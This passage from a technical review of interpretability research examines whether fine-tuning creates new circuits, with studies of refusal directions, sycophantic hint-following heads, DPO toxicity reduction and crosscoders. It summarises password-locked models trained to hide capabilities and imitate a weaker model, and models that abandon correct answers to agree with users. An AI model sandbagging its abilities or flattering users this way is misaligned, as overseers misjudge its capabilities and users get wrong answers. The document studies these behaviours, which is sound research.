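$$-\nabla_h\big(-\log p(r)\big) = w_r - \sum_v p(v)\,w_v,$$

where $w_v$ is the vector the model uses to calculate the logit of word $v$. Each example pushes the activation toward the vector for the refusal's first word and away from the average of the words the model currently expects. If most refusals in the data begin with "I'm sorry", requests about burglary and about poison push in similar directions, even though they have little else in common.

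Real training changes weights rather than activations, so the push also has to pass through the rest of the network. In OLMo-2 1B, Labunets found that the resulting changes partly lined up with the refusal direction. This supports the idea that refusal training shapes the direction, but it doesn't show that training created it, because the same push would also strengthen a weak tendency left by pretraining.

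### What the gate reads

A gate built during fine-tuning still needs information about the request. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether it uses the moral knowledge the model acquired in pretraining. The test used pairs of similar requests with opposite moral character, such as help embezzling from an employer and help keeping honest records. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations from one request into the run on the other and measured how far the model's state moved along two directions, one for refusing and one for judging something morally wrong.

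The patch was then restricted to a small number $k$ of moral directions. The transfer coefficient for a readout $r$, either refusal or judgment, is

$$R_r(k) = \frac{\text{change in } r \text{ when only } k \text{ moral directions are patched}}{\text{change in } r \text{ when the full patch is applied}}.$$

A value of 1 would mean that those $k$ directions carry everything relevant to the readout, and 0 that they carry nothing.

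| Moral directions patched | Transfer to judgment | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

As the subspace widens, moral judgment keeps using more of it, but refusal's use of it levels off after three directions. Random directions transferred almost nothing. Patching a single harmfulness direction gave a transfer of 0.33, about the same effect on refusal as any of the moral sets. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's gate responds to whether a request looks harmful and does not use most of the model's knowledge of right and wrong.

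The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the numbers support. A transfer of 0.33 leaves two thirds of the effect on refusal unexplained by the harm direction, and about three quarters of it lies outside the 16 moral directions. The experiment gives better evidence about what has little effect on the gate than about what affects it most.

Even that case rests on a small sample. The refusal results combine 23 original pairs with 19 from a replication that was inconclusive by itself. With all 42 pairs, the 95% interval for refusal at $k = 16$ runs from 0.13 to 0.41, which is below the 0.66 for judgment. But the one direct comparison of how much refusal and judgment depend on the moral subspace gave a difference of 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. That interval includes zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving the difference would take about 140 pairs.

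The result also depends on the layer. The table covers layer 16. At layer 12, the gap was much smaller, with transfer of 0.43 to refusal and 0.53 to judgment.

Other models don't all follow the pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral directions at layer 12 transferred 0.85 of the effect to refusal and 0.79 to judgment, against 0.59 for the harm direction alone, so its gate seems to respond to moral content broadly. Removing refusal from Llama also lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, as expected if the two share information. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, and 19 pairs were too few to classify it. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the study has only correlations. During reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace.

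The abstract describes the gate as newly built in four models, but the comparison of base and chat versions covers only OLMo-3. A single author did the work, preregistered the main tests and published the data behind them.

The measured direction may also represent the gate imperfectly. When Reblitz-Richardson erased it from the output of layer 16, OLMo-3 changed its decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests, while erasing random directions changed none. But 33 of those changes were new refusals and only 17 were new answers, so the refusal rate rose from 62% to 78%. A different intervention, based on layer 19, eliminated refusals. The 0.155 comes from layer 16, where the direction clearly affects the decision but erasing it doesn't simply turn refusals off.

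### What a low cosine can show

Using cosine similarity to decide where a mechanism came from assumes that the same mechanism would produce the same vector in both models, but it might not, for several reasons.

Refusal directions can differ a lot even within one model. Joad and colleagues computed one direction from harmful requests that a model refused and another from benign requests that it refused, each relative to benign requests that it answered. In one comparison, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.10, lower than the 0.155 between the directions from OLMo-3's base and chat models. Even directions from the same contrast averaged 0.70 when they came from different data. Wollschläger and colleagues constructed refusal directions to be perpendicular, so their similarity was zero, and each could still control refusal.

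Comparing harmful with harmless requests in a chat model also largely compares refusing with answering, whereas in a base model it may mainly compare subjects. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in chat models, so a base model's harm direction could have a low cosine similarity with a chat model's refusal direction even if the base model had its own refusal mechanism.

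An invented example with two dimensions shows how this could happen. Let the first number be the average difference between harmful and harmless requests along a harm direction, and the second the difference along a refusal direction:

$$d_{\text{base}} = (10,\ 1), \qquad d_{\text{chat}} = (0.5,\ 10).$$

The base model mostly registers harm and leans slightly toward refusal. Fine-tuning makes the refusal component ten times as strong, and the harm component largely disappears from the token where the researcher measures. The cosine similarity is

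$$\frac{10 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 10}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{100.25}} \approx 0.15.$$

That is close to the value in OLMo-3, even though fine-tuning here has only changed how strongly the model uses two directions it already had. Nothing shows that this happened in OLMo-3, but the cosine alone can't rule it out.

The same example resolves the apparent contradiction with Arditi and colleagues, who found that base models' activations on harmful prompts line up with the chat model's refusal direction. Harmful and harmless requests in the base model still differ by about 1.5 units along $d_{\text{chat}}$. If requests of the same kind typically vary by only 0.5 units along that direction, the two groups are easy to tell apart. A direction can therefore separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base model even if it accounts for only a small part of the total difference between them. This is especially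 likely when activations vary little along the direction, as they do along OLMo-3's gate.

The choice of token is another problem. Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal at a token in the chat template, but averaged the moral directions over the words of ordinary text. A base model was trained on much more ordinary text than chat templates. Some of the difference between 0.757 and 0.155 could therefore come from fine-tuning changing how the model handles template tokens in general. A better control would be a direction unrelated to refusal, measured at the same token in both models.

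Fine-tuning can also change the coordinates in which a model represents something without changing its function, as the 40-degree rotation of the moral subspace suggests. Researchers can try to correct for this by fitting a map from one model's activations to the other's, but the map can make unrelated directions look similar. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used such maps between models with different architectures and found that even a random direction, once mapped, could have a cosine similarity of 0.515 to the target's refusal direction, because the map was biased toward it. The paper recommends basing claims of transfer on behavioral and structural tests instead of geometric similarity.

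### Do the findings conflict?

Most of the findings on the two sides are about different questions. A base model's refusals show that pretraining can produce the behavior, but a fine-tuned model may refuse in a different way. LLaMA 1 and Vicuna both refuse, for example, but seem to do it differently. A low cosine similarity shows that the main difference between harmful and harmless prompts has changed direction, but it doesn't show whether the base model could already refuse.

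The disagreement is about how much of the chat model's mechanism already worked before fine-tuning. For Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, the erasing experiments suggest that a good part of it did. For OLMo-3, the geometry suggests that little of it did, though no intervention on the base model supports this. The models' pretraining data also differed, and the amount of chatbot text and instruction data in it could account for much of the difference in results. Each answer may be correct for the models it covers.

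The results are easier to reconcile if the gate is treated as several parts. OLMo-3's base model already distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in a stable way, and base models in general can write refusals. Fine-tuning appears to most affect the connection between recognizing harm and refusing, at the tokens just before the answer. Before fine-tuning, that connection may have been usable in some models and barely present in others.

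Running both kinds of test on the same model would do much to settle the question. Reblitz-Richardson's study doesn't report how often the OLMo-3 base model refuses, or whether those refusals depend on the chat model's gate direction. If the base model refused some harmful requests and stopped when researchers erased that direction, fine-tuning would have merely strengthened an existing mechanism that the 0.155 doesn't reflect. If its refusals continued unchanged, they would have another source, and the case that fine-tuning built OLMo-3's gate would be much stronger. Repeating the test at successive fine-tuning checkpoints would show when refusals begin to depend on the gate.

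## Do other fine-tuned behaviors have the same structure?

The origin of the refusal gate is hard to settle partly because researchers mostly found the mechanism in chat models first and then looked for traces of it in base models. For some other behaviors, they studied the base model first or planted the hidden ability themselves. In one of these cases fine-tuning strengthens an existing circuit, while in another it may have largely replaced the circuit. Only some of the cases involve a gate.

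### A circuit that fine-tuning strengthens

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is where. (A different Prakash led the work on backup features for refusal.) Its prompts place seven objects in seven boxes and end with an unfinished sentence about one of the boxes, such as "Box F contains the". The researchers gave these prompts to Meta's Llama-7B and to three models fine-tuned from it: Vicuna, trained on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat, both trained on arithmetic. Arithmetic training raised accuracy on this task from 66% to 82%, even though it involved no boxes.

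The researchers first mapped the circuit in the base model. They used path patching, which replaces an activation only along the connection between two chosen components, to find the heads that directly affect the answer, and then worked backward to the heads that affect those. The circuit has 72 heads in four groups. The first group collects information about each part of the text, the second finds the position of the object in question, the third passes that position to the last token, and the fourth uses it to attend to the object and retrieve its name.

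They then replaced the output of each head outside the 72 with its average and measured what the 72 heads could do alone, in the base model and in the models fine-tuned from it.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
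| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original heads kept 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random sets of 72 heads scored close to zero. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly enhances an existing mechanism.

That percentage includes what the base model could already do. Arithmetic training added 16 points of accuracy, and the original 72 heads, with their new weights, account for only 6 or 7 of those points. When the researchers mapped the arithmetic models' circuits from scratch, they found 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72. The additional heads had the same four roles as the old ones, so the procedure had gained no new step. Path patching gives no clear cutoff for how many heads to include, so the circuits' sizes depend partly on the researchers' choices. The experiment also left every MLP in place, and changes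 in the MLPs may have contributed to the gain.

The researchers also inserted the output of the last group of heads from an arithmetic model into the base model, which raised the base model's accuracy to the arithmetic model's level. The base model could evidently use the improved signal without retraining. A chat model's refusal direction also works in its base model, but in this study the base model was shown to perform the task by itself, using the same heads.

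Entity tracking has no gate, because fine-tuning improved the computation and blocked nothing. The arithmetic models have a larger circuit if a circuit is defined by its components, but the same circuit if it is defined by the steps those components carry out, so whether the circuit counts as new depends on the definition.

### Old heads that chat format activates

Language models often abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. A common explanation for this form of sycophancy is that preference training teaches it, since human raters can prefer responses that agree with them. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested that explanation on multiple-choice questions with four kinds of misleading hint. The simplest was a sentence such as "I think the answer is B." The others were a false record that the model had already chosen the wrong option, an irrelevant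 fact about that option, and an earlier example showing the same question with a wrong answer.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers took questions where a hint had changed a correct answer and restored individual heads to their activations from the prompt without the hint. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, restoring eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers across the four kinds of hint. Restoring eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the effect was spread over more heads.

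The test format accounts for much of the apparent tendency of chat models to follow wrong hints more than base models do. In chat format, four of the six base models answered few questions correctly even without a hint, so they had few correct answers that a wrong hint could change. In plain text, base models often followed wrong hints, and in four of the six families the fine-tuned version changed its answers significantly less often than the base version.

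Gupta and colleagues also copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the chat model. The query weights help determine where a head attends, and the output weights determine what it writes to the residual stream. The chat model still followed hints about as often as before, so changes to these weights don't explain the difference between the two models. The test can't rule out that other changes matter, because the heads with copied weights still receive their input from the chat model's earlier layers.

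Fine-tuning the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, was enough to activate the heads in chat format. In that format, the model then followed wrong hints at least as often as a version given supervised fine-tuning on about 939,000 examples. Restoring the eight heads found earlier reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of code had a similar effect. The comparison is slightly unfair because the briefly trained models answered only 48% to 54% of the questions correctly without a hint, against 73% for the fully trained one, and a less accurate model may be easier to mislead.

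Even without fine-tuning, placing eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question raised the share of hinted prompts on which the base model chose the suggested wrong option from 22% to 69%. The researchers also wrote the same eight texts as questions and answers without chat roles. On questions that the model could answer correctly with either version, it followed the hint in 46% of cases after the chat turns and in none after the version without roles. So the format of the prompt seems to turn the behavior on or off. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal in Llama-3 8B also depends heavily on the chat template, but developers train refusal on purpose, while following hints can appear as a side effect of learning to take part in a dialogue.

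### How reinforcement learning strengthened the hints

The open model families Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 include checkpoints from before and after their last stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a hint raised the probability of the wrong option at each checkpoint. The hint raised it more after the last stage than before in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of those differences were statistically significant. The exception was a Tulu model with 70 billion parameters, but that stage had changed its weights 45 times less than it changed those of the 8-billion-parameter version.

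They then tried to locate the change. In six middle layers, the researchers ran one checkpoint with the attention patterns (the weights that heads give to earlier tokens) that the other checkpoint produced on the same prompt, and left everything else as it was. If $s$ is the effect of a hint on the probability of the wrong option, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

$$M = \frac{s_{\text{after swap}} - s_{\text{own}}}{s_{\text{other}} - s_{\text{own}}}.$$

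For example, suppose a hint adds 20 percentage points at the earlier checkpoint and 30 at the later one. If the swap raises the earlier checkpoint's figure to 27 points, $M$ is 0.7. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both groups of models, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, and in both directions. For two kinds of hint set aside for a later test, $M$ was between 0.48 and 0.78 in the three cases with a difference large enough to measure.

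Tulu failed the first control experiment under the rule the researchers had set in advance. Random sets of six layers that happened to include layer 17, which contains an important head, moved 63% to 74% of the difference, as much as the chosen layers did. The researchers then ran 20 new random sets for each model, leaving out layers known to be involved, including layer 17 in Tulu, and all of these moved less than 30%. The second result is evidence that the effect is specific, but intervening outside the six middle layers can also produce it. When the researchers adjusted attention only in the heads that focus on the suggested letter, Tulu moved no closer to the other checkpoint, so the strength of the behavior depends on more of the network than those heads.

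This circuit also carries useful information, so "sycophancy circuit" is too narrow a name. In Gemma 2 2B, reducing attention to the hint by a factor of ten removed 75% of the wrong answers that a misleading hint had added and 76% of the accuracy that a correct hint had added. The heads seem to be part of a general route for using suggestions in the prompt, and the last training stage increased the influence of that route. The heads contributed only modestly to sycophantic answers outside multiple choice.

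### Toxic language after preference optimization

Training against toxic language resembles safety training more closely, because both are meant to keep certain content out of the output. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO on pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less toxic. Its average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic output fell from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1.

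To see how, they wrote the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x).$$

The vector $k_i$ determines which states of the residual stream activate neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to that stream when active. Using a linear probe for toxicity, the researchers found the 128 neurons whose $v_i$ pointed most strongly toward abusive language. DPO barely changed these neurons. The cosine similarity between the weights before and after training was above 0.99 throughout the network.

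The neurons nevertheless became less active, because many small changes in earlier layers had together moved the residual stream away from the states that activate them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it. To check this, they made a few of the neurons easier to activate, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458.

This bypass differs from the wrappers in Jain and colleagues' toy models, which researchers could trace to a few components in the later layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the training objective may explain the difference. DPO discourages large departures from the original model, which could favor tiny changes everywhere over a large change in one place. They didn't train a model without that constraint to test this.

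*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which shares an author with the first study, later disputed the role of the toxic neurons. The researchers took four models before DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by making these neurons less active, this should have reduced toxicity nearly as much as DPO did. It reproduced only 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B.

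DPO slightly changed the activations of neurons throughout the MLPs. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons wrote less in the toxic direction, and the rest wrote more, leaving a small net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed to the reduction into four groups, by whether they wrote toward or against toxicity and whether their activation had been positive or negative. Applying the changes in all four groups to the original models reproduced about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama, 94% in Gemma and 120% in the other two.

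The figures could easily exceed 100% of DPO's own effect because the researchers transferred only the changes that reduce toxicity and left out those that increase it. The experiment is good evidence that the effect is spread across a large part of the network, but weaker evidence that the four groups are meaningful units.

Both studies are compatible with the ability to produce toxic text surviving DPO, which matters most for hidden abilities. Lee's intervention shows that the toxic neurons can still produce toxic text when they are active enough, and Yang's shows that making them less active doesn't fully explain how DPO reduced toxicity. Both found that DPO barely changed the weights. The return of toxicity in Lee's intervention is better evidence that the ability survived than the small weight changes are, but it comes only from GPT-2.

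It is also unclear whether DPO created a gate here. Both studies measured toxicity on prompts that provoke it, so they can't distinguish a gate from a shift that applied to every prompt.

### Gates around a known ability

In the toxicity experiments, as with refusal, researchers have to infer what a model can still do. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training language models to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Anyone with the password can confirm that the capabilities survive. The gate also depends on the input by design.

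A few high-quality demonstrations of the task were often enough to restore the full ability without the password. Training on one locked capability could also release others, including some with a different password, so the locks don't seem to have been entirely independent.

These models show that fine-tuning can put a gate in front of an intact ability, making the model convincingly appear to lack it. They don't show how often ordinary training does this. The password is also a much simpler signal than harmfulness, which a refusal gate has to detect in many different wordings. Because the evidence comes from the models' outputs, it doesn't identify the components that form the password gate or show whether they resemble those of a refusal gate.

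Reasoning models may have a gate that works in the opposite direction, by activating an ability. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff et al., 2025) claims that base models can already carry out the individual steps of a long solution, such as checking a result or returning to an earlier point, and that further training teaches them when to do so.

The researchers tested this with a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model. The base model wrote the solution, and the researchers used the reasoning model to determine which tokens to steer. At those tokens, they prompted particular kinds of reasoning step by adding directions to the base model's activations. On two collections of mathematics problems, the hybrid closed as much as 91% of the performance gap between the two models. They steered only 12% of the tokens and did not change the base model's weights.

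The result is strong evidence that much of the machinery already exists in the base model, though 91% is the best case. The learned part may still be substantial, because knowing when to check an intermediate result may require a good understanding of the problem, and the hybrid relied on the trained model for this. The added directions may also have contributed something that the base model wouldn't have produced on its own. If the claim holds, the new part is a form of routing, as in refusal, but it has to respond to the state of an unfinished solution as well as to the user's request.

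### When training changes the way a model writes

All the models discussed so far are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and use only the text to the left. A masked diffusion model starts with some tokens hidden and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Developers can convert an autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model through further training, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. This conversion is more likely than ordinary fine-tuning to involve real rewiring, because the original model never used text to the right.

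Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two models with their converted versions, Qwen2.5-7B with Dream and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA. Two of their four tasks can be solved from the text to the left of the answer alone: working out which of two people in a short story received something, and completing a year so that it is later than a given one. The other two place constraints on the whole answer. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and in infilling it has to supply a missing phrase that fits the text on both sides.

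For each model and task, the researchers estimated how much every connection between components contributed to the answer and kept the 1,000 most influential. They measured overlap as the number of connections that the two models share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J = \frac{|E_{\text{before}} \cap E_{\text{after}}|}{|E_{\text{before}} \cup E_{\text{after}}|}.$$

They also calculated the average layer of the influential components, weighted by influence.

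| Task | Overlap, Qwen and Dream | Average layer, Qwen to Dream | Overlap, LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient in a story | 0.193 | 17.5 to 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 to 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 to 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 to 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225 | 13.7 to 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 to 3.9 |

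An overlap of 0.193 means Qwen and Dream share about 324 of their 1,000 connections, while 0.008 means they share about 16. On the story task, removing the shared connections lowered accuracy to 28.1%, whereas removing an equal number of unshared connections left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, the influential computation moved from the middle of the network to the first few layers, and removing those early structures hurt performance much more than the control removals did.

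Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion keeps old pathways where they still suit the task and reorganizes the computation where they don't. The average layers support this in both pairs of models. The overlaps support it less consistently, since Qwen and Dream share more connections on infilling, which requires text from both sides, than on the story task, which doesn't.

There are also reasons to be careful about calling the result a new circuit. The researchers stress that the 1,000 connections summarize the strongest influences and aren't a complete circuit. They analyzed only examples that both models solved, about a fifth of the total for Countdown. Dream solved 47.7% of the Countdown problems and Qwen 23.6%, so the analysis leaves out the problems that only Dream, the converted model, can solve, where a new computation would be most likely. The study also compares only these two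 pairs, so it has no ordinary fine-tuned model to show how low the overlap would be without a change in the way the model writes.

Even so, it is the clearest sign among these cases that further training can move a computation to a different part of the network. The training changed how the model solves certain tasks, but it did not add anything like a gate that controls when the model uses an old ability.

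### Different ways of teaching a model to refuse

Different methods produced these behaviors, so it is hard to know whether the behavior or the method explains the differences in structure. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, kept the behavior fixed and varied the method. They used three methods to teach three base models to refuse harmful requests. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the second was supervised fine-tuning on examples that reason about whether a request is safe before responding. The third was ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which trains on preferred and rejected responses, as DPO does, but needs no separate reference model.

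In all three base models, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. The researchers then used activation patching to find which late components affected refusal.

| Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head in layer 30 works strongly against refusal | The MLP in layer 31 strongly promotes refusal | Effect spread over several MLPs |
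| Gemma-2-9B | Similar effects in all tested components | Uneven effects, mostly in MLPs | Similar effects in all tested components |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs promote refusal | One late MLP works strongly against refusal | Late MLPs promote refusal |

The training method therefore seems to affect which components control refusal, but the base model also matters, since MLPs dominated in Qwen whatever the method. The base models also differed in how separate refusal was from other abilities. Steering the ordinarily fine-tuned Llama model toward refusal reduced its accuracy on exam questions from 35.5% to zero. In the corresponding Gemma model, accuracy stayed between 53% and 55%. Arditi and colleagues found that erasing the refusal direction from finished chat models did little damage, but adding a large amount of it can evidently be much more harmful in some models.

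The training data differed between methods, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the comparison as controlled, with the same data for every method. The two kinds of supervised fine-tuning used 20,000 prompts, most of them harmless, while ORPO used a different set of 11,179 because it needs pairs of responses. Training with reasoning also adds a large amount of text that the other methods lack. The contrast between ORPO and ordinary fine-tuning could therefore come partly from the data.

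The models also didn't learn to refuse equally well. On one set of harmful requests, the Llama base model gave harmful responses 65.5% of the time. This fell to 34.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 6.7% with reasoning and 1.2% with ORPO. The model trained with ordinary fine-tuning refused 59.6% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 34.4% for the ORPO model. Some of the internal differences may reflect how accurately each model had learned to refuse, and a less effective method might produce a similar structure after more training.

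A low similarity between the directions could also come from a difference in timing. In Gemma and Qwen, the reasoning models write out their reasoning before they accept or refuse, so their activations at the end of the prompt may mostly reflect that they are about to start reasoning, while those of the other models reflect an immediate decision. The detailed results for Gemma are also unstable, since resampling the prompts considerably changed the ranking of components for ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, though not for training with reasoning.

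The most reliable finding is that training with reasoning differs from the other training methods in all three models. Results about one model's refusal gate may therefore not apply to a model trained with a different method, even if both share a base model.

### The cases compared

The table includes refusal for comparison. Several of the behaviors combine old abilities with new control over their use, but only some of them have a demonstrated gate.

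| Case | What is old | What is new | Does the effect depend on the input? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Ability to answer, recognition of harm, ability to write refusals | A reliable connection from recognizing harm to refusing, which some base models may partly have | Yes, on whether the request seems harmful | Strong for the gate, mixed on how much of it is new |
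| Entity tracking | A circuit of 72 heads that works in four steps | A stronger signal, and about 100 more heads in the same roles | No gate | Strong for reuse, but from one task and one base model |
| Following wrong hints | Heads that carry the hint, already in use in plain text | Use of these heads in chat format, and a stronger effect after reinforcement learning | Yes, on the hint and the chat format | Strong in multiple choice, limited in free-form answers |
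| Less toxic language after DPO | Neurons that write toxic language, with almost unchanged weights | Many small shifts in activation across the network | Not established | Strong for a distributed change, but only GPT-2 shows that the old neurons can restore toxicity |
| Password-locked models | The full ability, by construction | A lock that responds to the password | Yes, by design | Strong that such gates are possible, weak on how common they are |
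| Reasoning models | Individual reasoning steps | Control over when to use them | Yes, on the state of the solution | Moderate, since a trained model supplied the timing |
| Conversion to masked diffusion | Some influential connections, especially for one of the tasks that need only the text on the left | Computation in early layers for tasks with constraints on the whole answer | Differs by task, but no gate | Suggestive of rewiring, without complete circuits or an ordinary fine-tuned model for comparison |

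## Does a learned gate count as a new circuit?

Whether a learned gate counts as a new circuit depends on what "new" means. It could mean that the gate has new components or connections, uses a new direction in activation space, or computes a new function from inputs to outputs. It could also mean that the gate works without relying on parts formed during pretraining, or that it is too large to count as an adjustment. Refusal meets some of these criteria but not others.

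| Criterion | How researchers test it | Is the refusal gate new? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components or connections | Overlap between circuits found before and after training | Partly | The heads and MLPs are old. The connection from recognizing harm to refusing may be new in some models and only stronger in others |
| Direction | Cosine similarity, shared feature dictionaries, moving a direction between models | In some models | OLMo-3's direction looks mostly new, while Qwen 1.5 seems to have kept much of an old one |
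| Input-output function | Comparing how base and chat models respond | In degree | Some base models already refuse many harmful requests |
| Independence from old parts | Copying activations or weights between runs or models | No | The gate needs earlier layers to recognize harm and later layers to produce the refusal |
| Size | Counting dimensions, components or weights | Depends on the unit | One direction can control refusal, but dozens of heads contribute to it |

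### Connections

Researchers look for new connections by finding the most influential ones before and after training and measuring how much the two sets overlap, using Kong and colleagues' method.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, tracked how circuits changed as models were fine-tuned on mathematical tasks, such as continuing a number sequence. Earlier studies had mostly seen fine-tuning improve old circuits. Wang, Hu and colleagues suspected this was because the base models in those studies could already do the tasks, so they chose tasks that their base models did badly. At each checkpoint, they kept the 5% of connections with the most influence. They found that the connections changed two to three times as fast as the components, and concluded that training had reorganized the connections into a new circuit.

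Part of this difference comes from how they counted. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so components will tend to look more stable than connections. Their measure also adds up the changes between successive checkpoints, so a connection that drops out and later returns counts twice. The more serious problem is that a connection enters the circuit by rising into the top 5%, and it may have been just below the cutoff before. A low overlap therefore doesn't show whether training created the new connections or slightly strengthened existing ones.

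The search for circuits is also unstable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled the prompts for three simple language tasks and searched for the circuit again, without changing the model. Across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from the same model had an average overlap of only 0.56. An overlap of 0.56 between a base model and its chat version would therefore not show that training had changed anything. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

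The choice of search settings can matter even more. On the later-year task that Kong and colleagues also used, the search found a circuit of 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model under one group of settings and a circuit of 10 under another. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither was clearly better, but they shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. On another task, the overlap fell to 0.071. That result is weaker evidence about rival explanations, because the circuits' outputs differed from the model's on about 70% of the prompts.

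Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that some of the instability may be noise that more data would reduce. But a network can also contain more than one circuit for the same behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate circuit, and found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behavior. For language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong non-uniqueness as having two circuits that both reproduce the model's behavior within some tolerance but share few connections. If refusal has two such circuits, a search could return one in the base model and the other in the chat model, even though both models contain both.

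High overlap can be just as misleading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap heavily across different tasks, and that removing one task's circuit damages other tasks as much as its own. Finding the same heads in a base model and a chat model is therefore weak evidence that they do the same job in both. Similarly, the heads that follow a user's wrong hints turned out to follow correct ones too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that different prompt templates for the same task lead to systematically different circuits, so comparing a base model on plain text with a chat model on chat prompts mixes the effects of training and prompt format.

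### Directions

In OLMo-3, the base and chat models' directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.155, which suggests that the chat model's direction is new. Researchers can compare many features at once with a crosscoder, a shared dictionary of features for two models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined how well it works on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

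A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns from both models' activations on the same text. For each input $x$, feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j(x)$ that applies to both models, but it has a separate direction in each. Leaving out constant terms,

$$h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has length zero, the feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction of the base model's activations. Researchers compare the two lengths with

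$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

$\Delta_j$ is 0.5 if the two directions are equally long and 1 if only the chat model has one. Minder and colleagues label a feature chat-only if $\Delta_j$ is at least 0.9.

The original crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, but most were not specific to the chat model. Its training loss penalizes the length of every direction, so training can shrink a feature's base-model direction to zero when the base model uses that feature only weakly. The base model may also represent the same concept through a combination of other features. Minder and colleagues detected both problems by measuring how much of the base model's activations each supposedly chat-only feature could explain. They also found pairs of features, one labeled chat-only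 and the other base-only, that pointed in the same direction. A crosscoder that kept only the most active features and had no length penalty largely avoided these errors.

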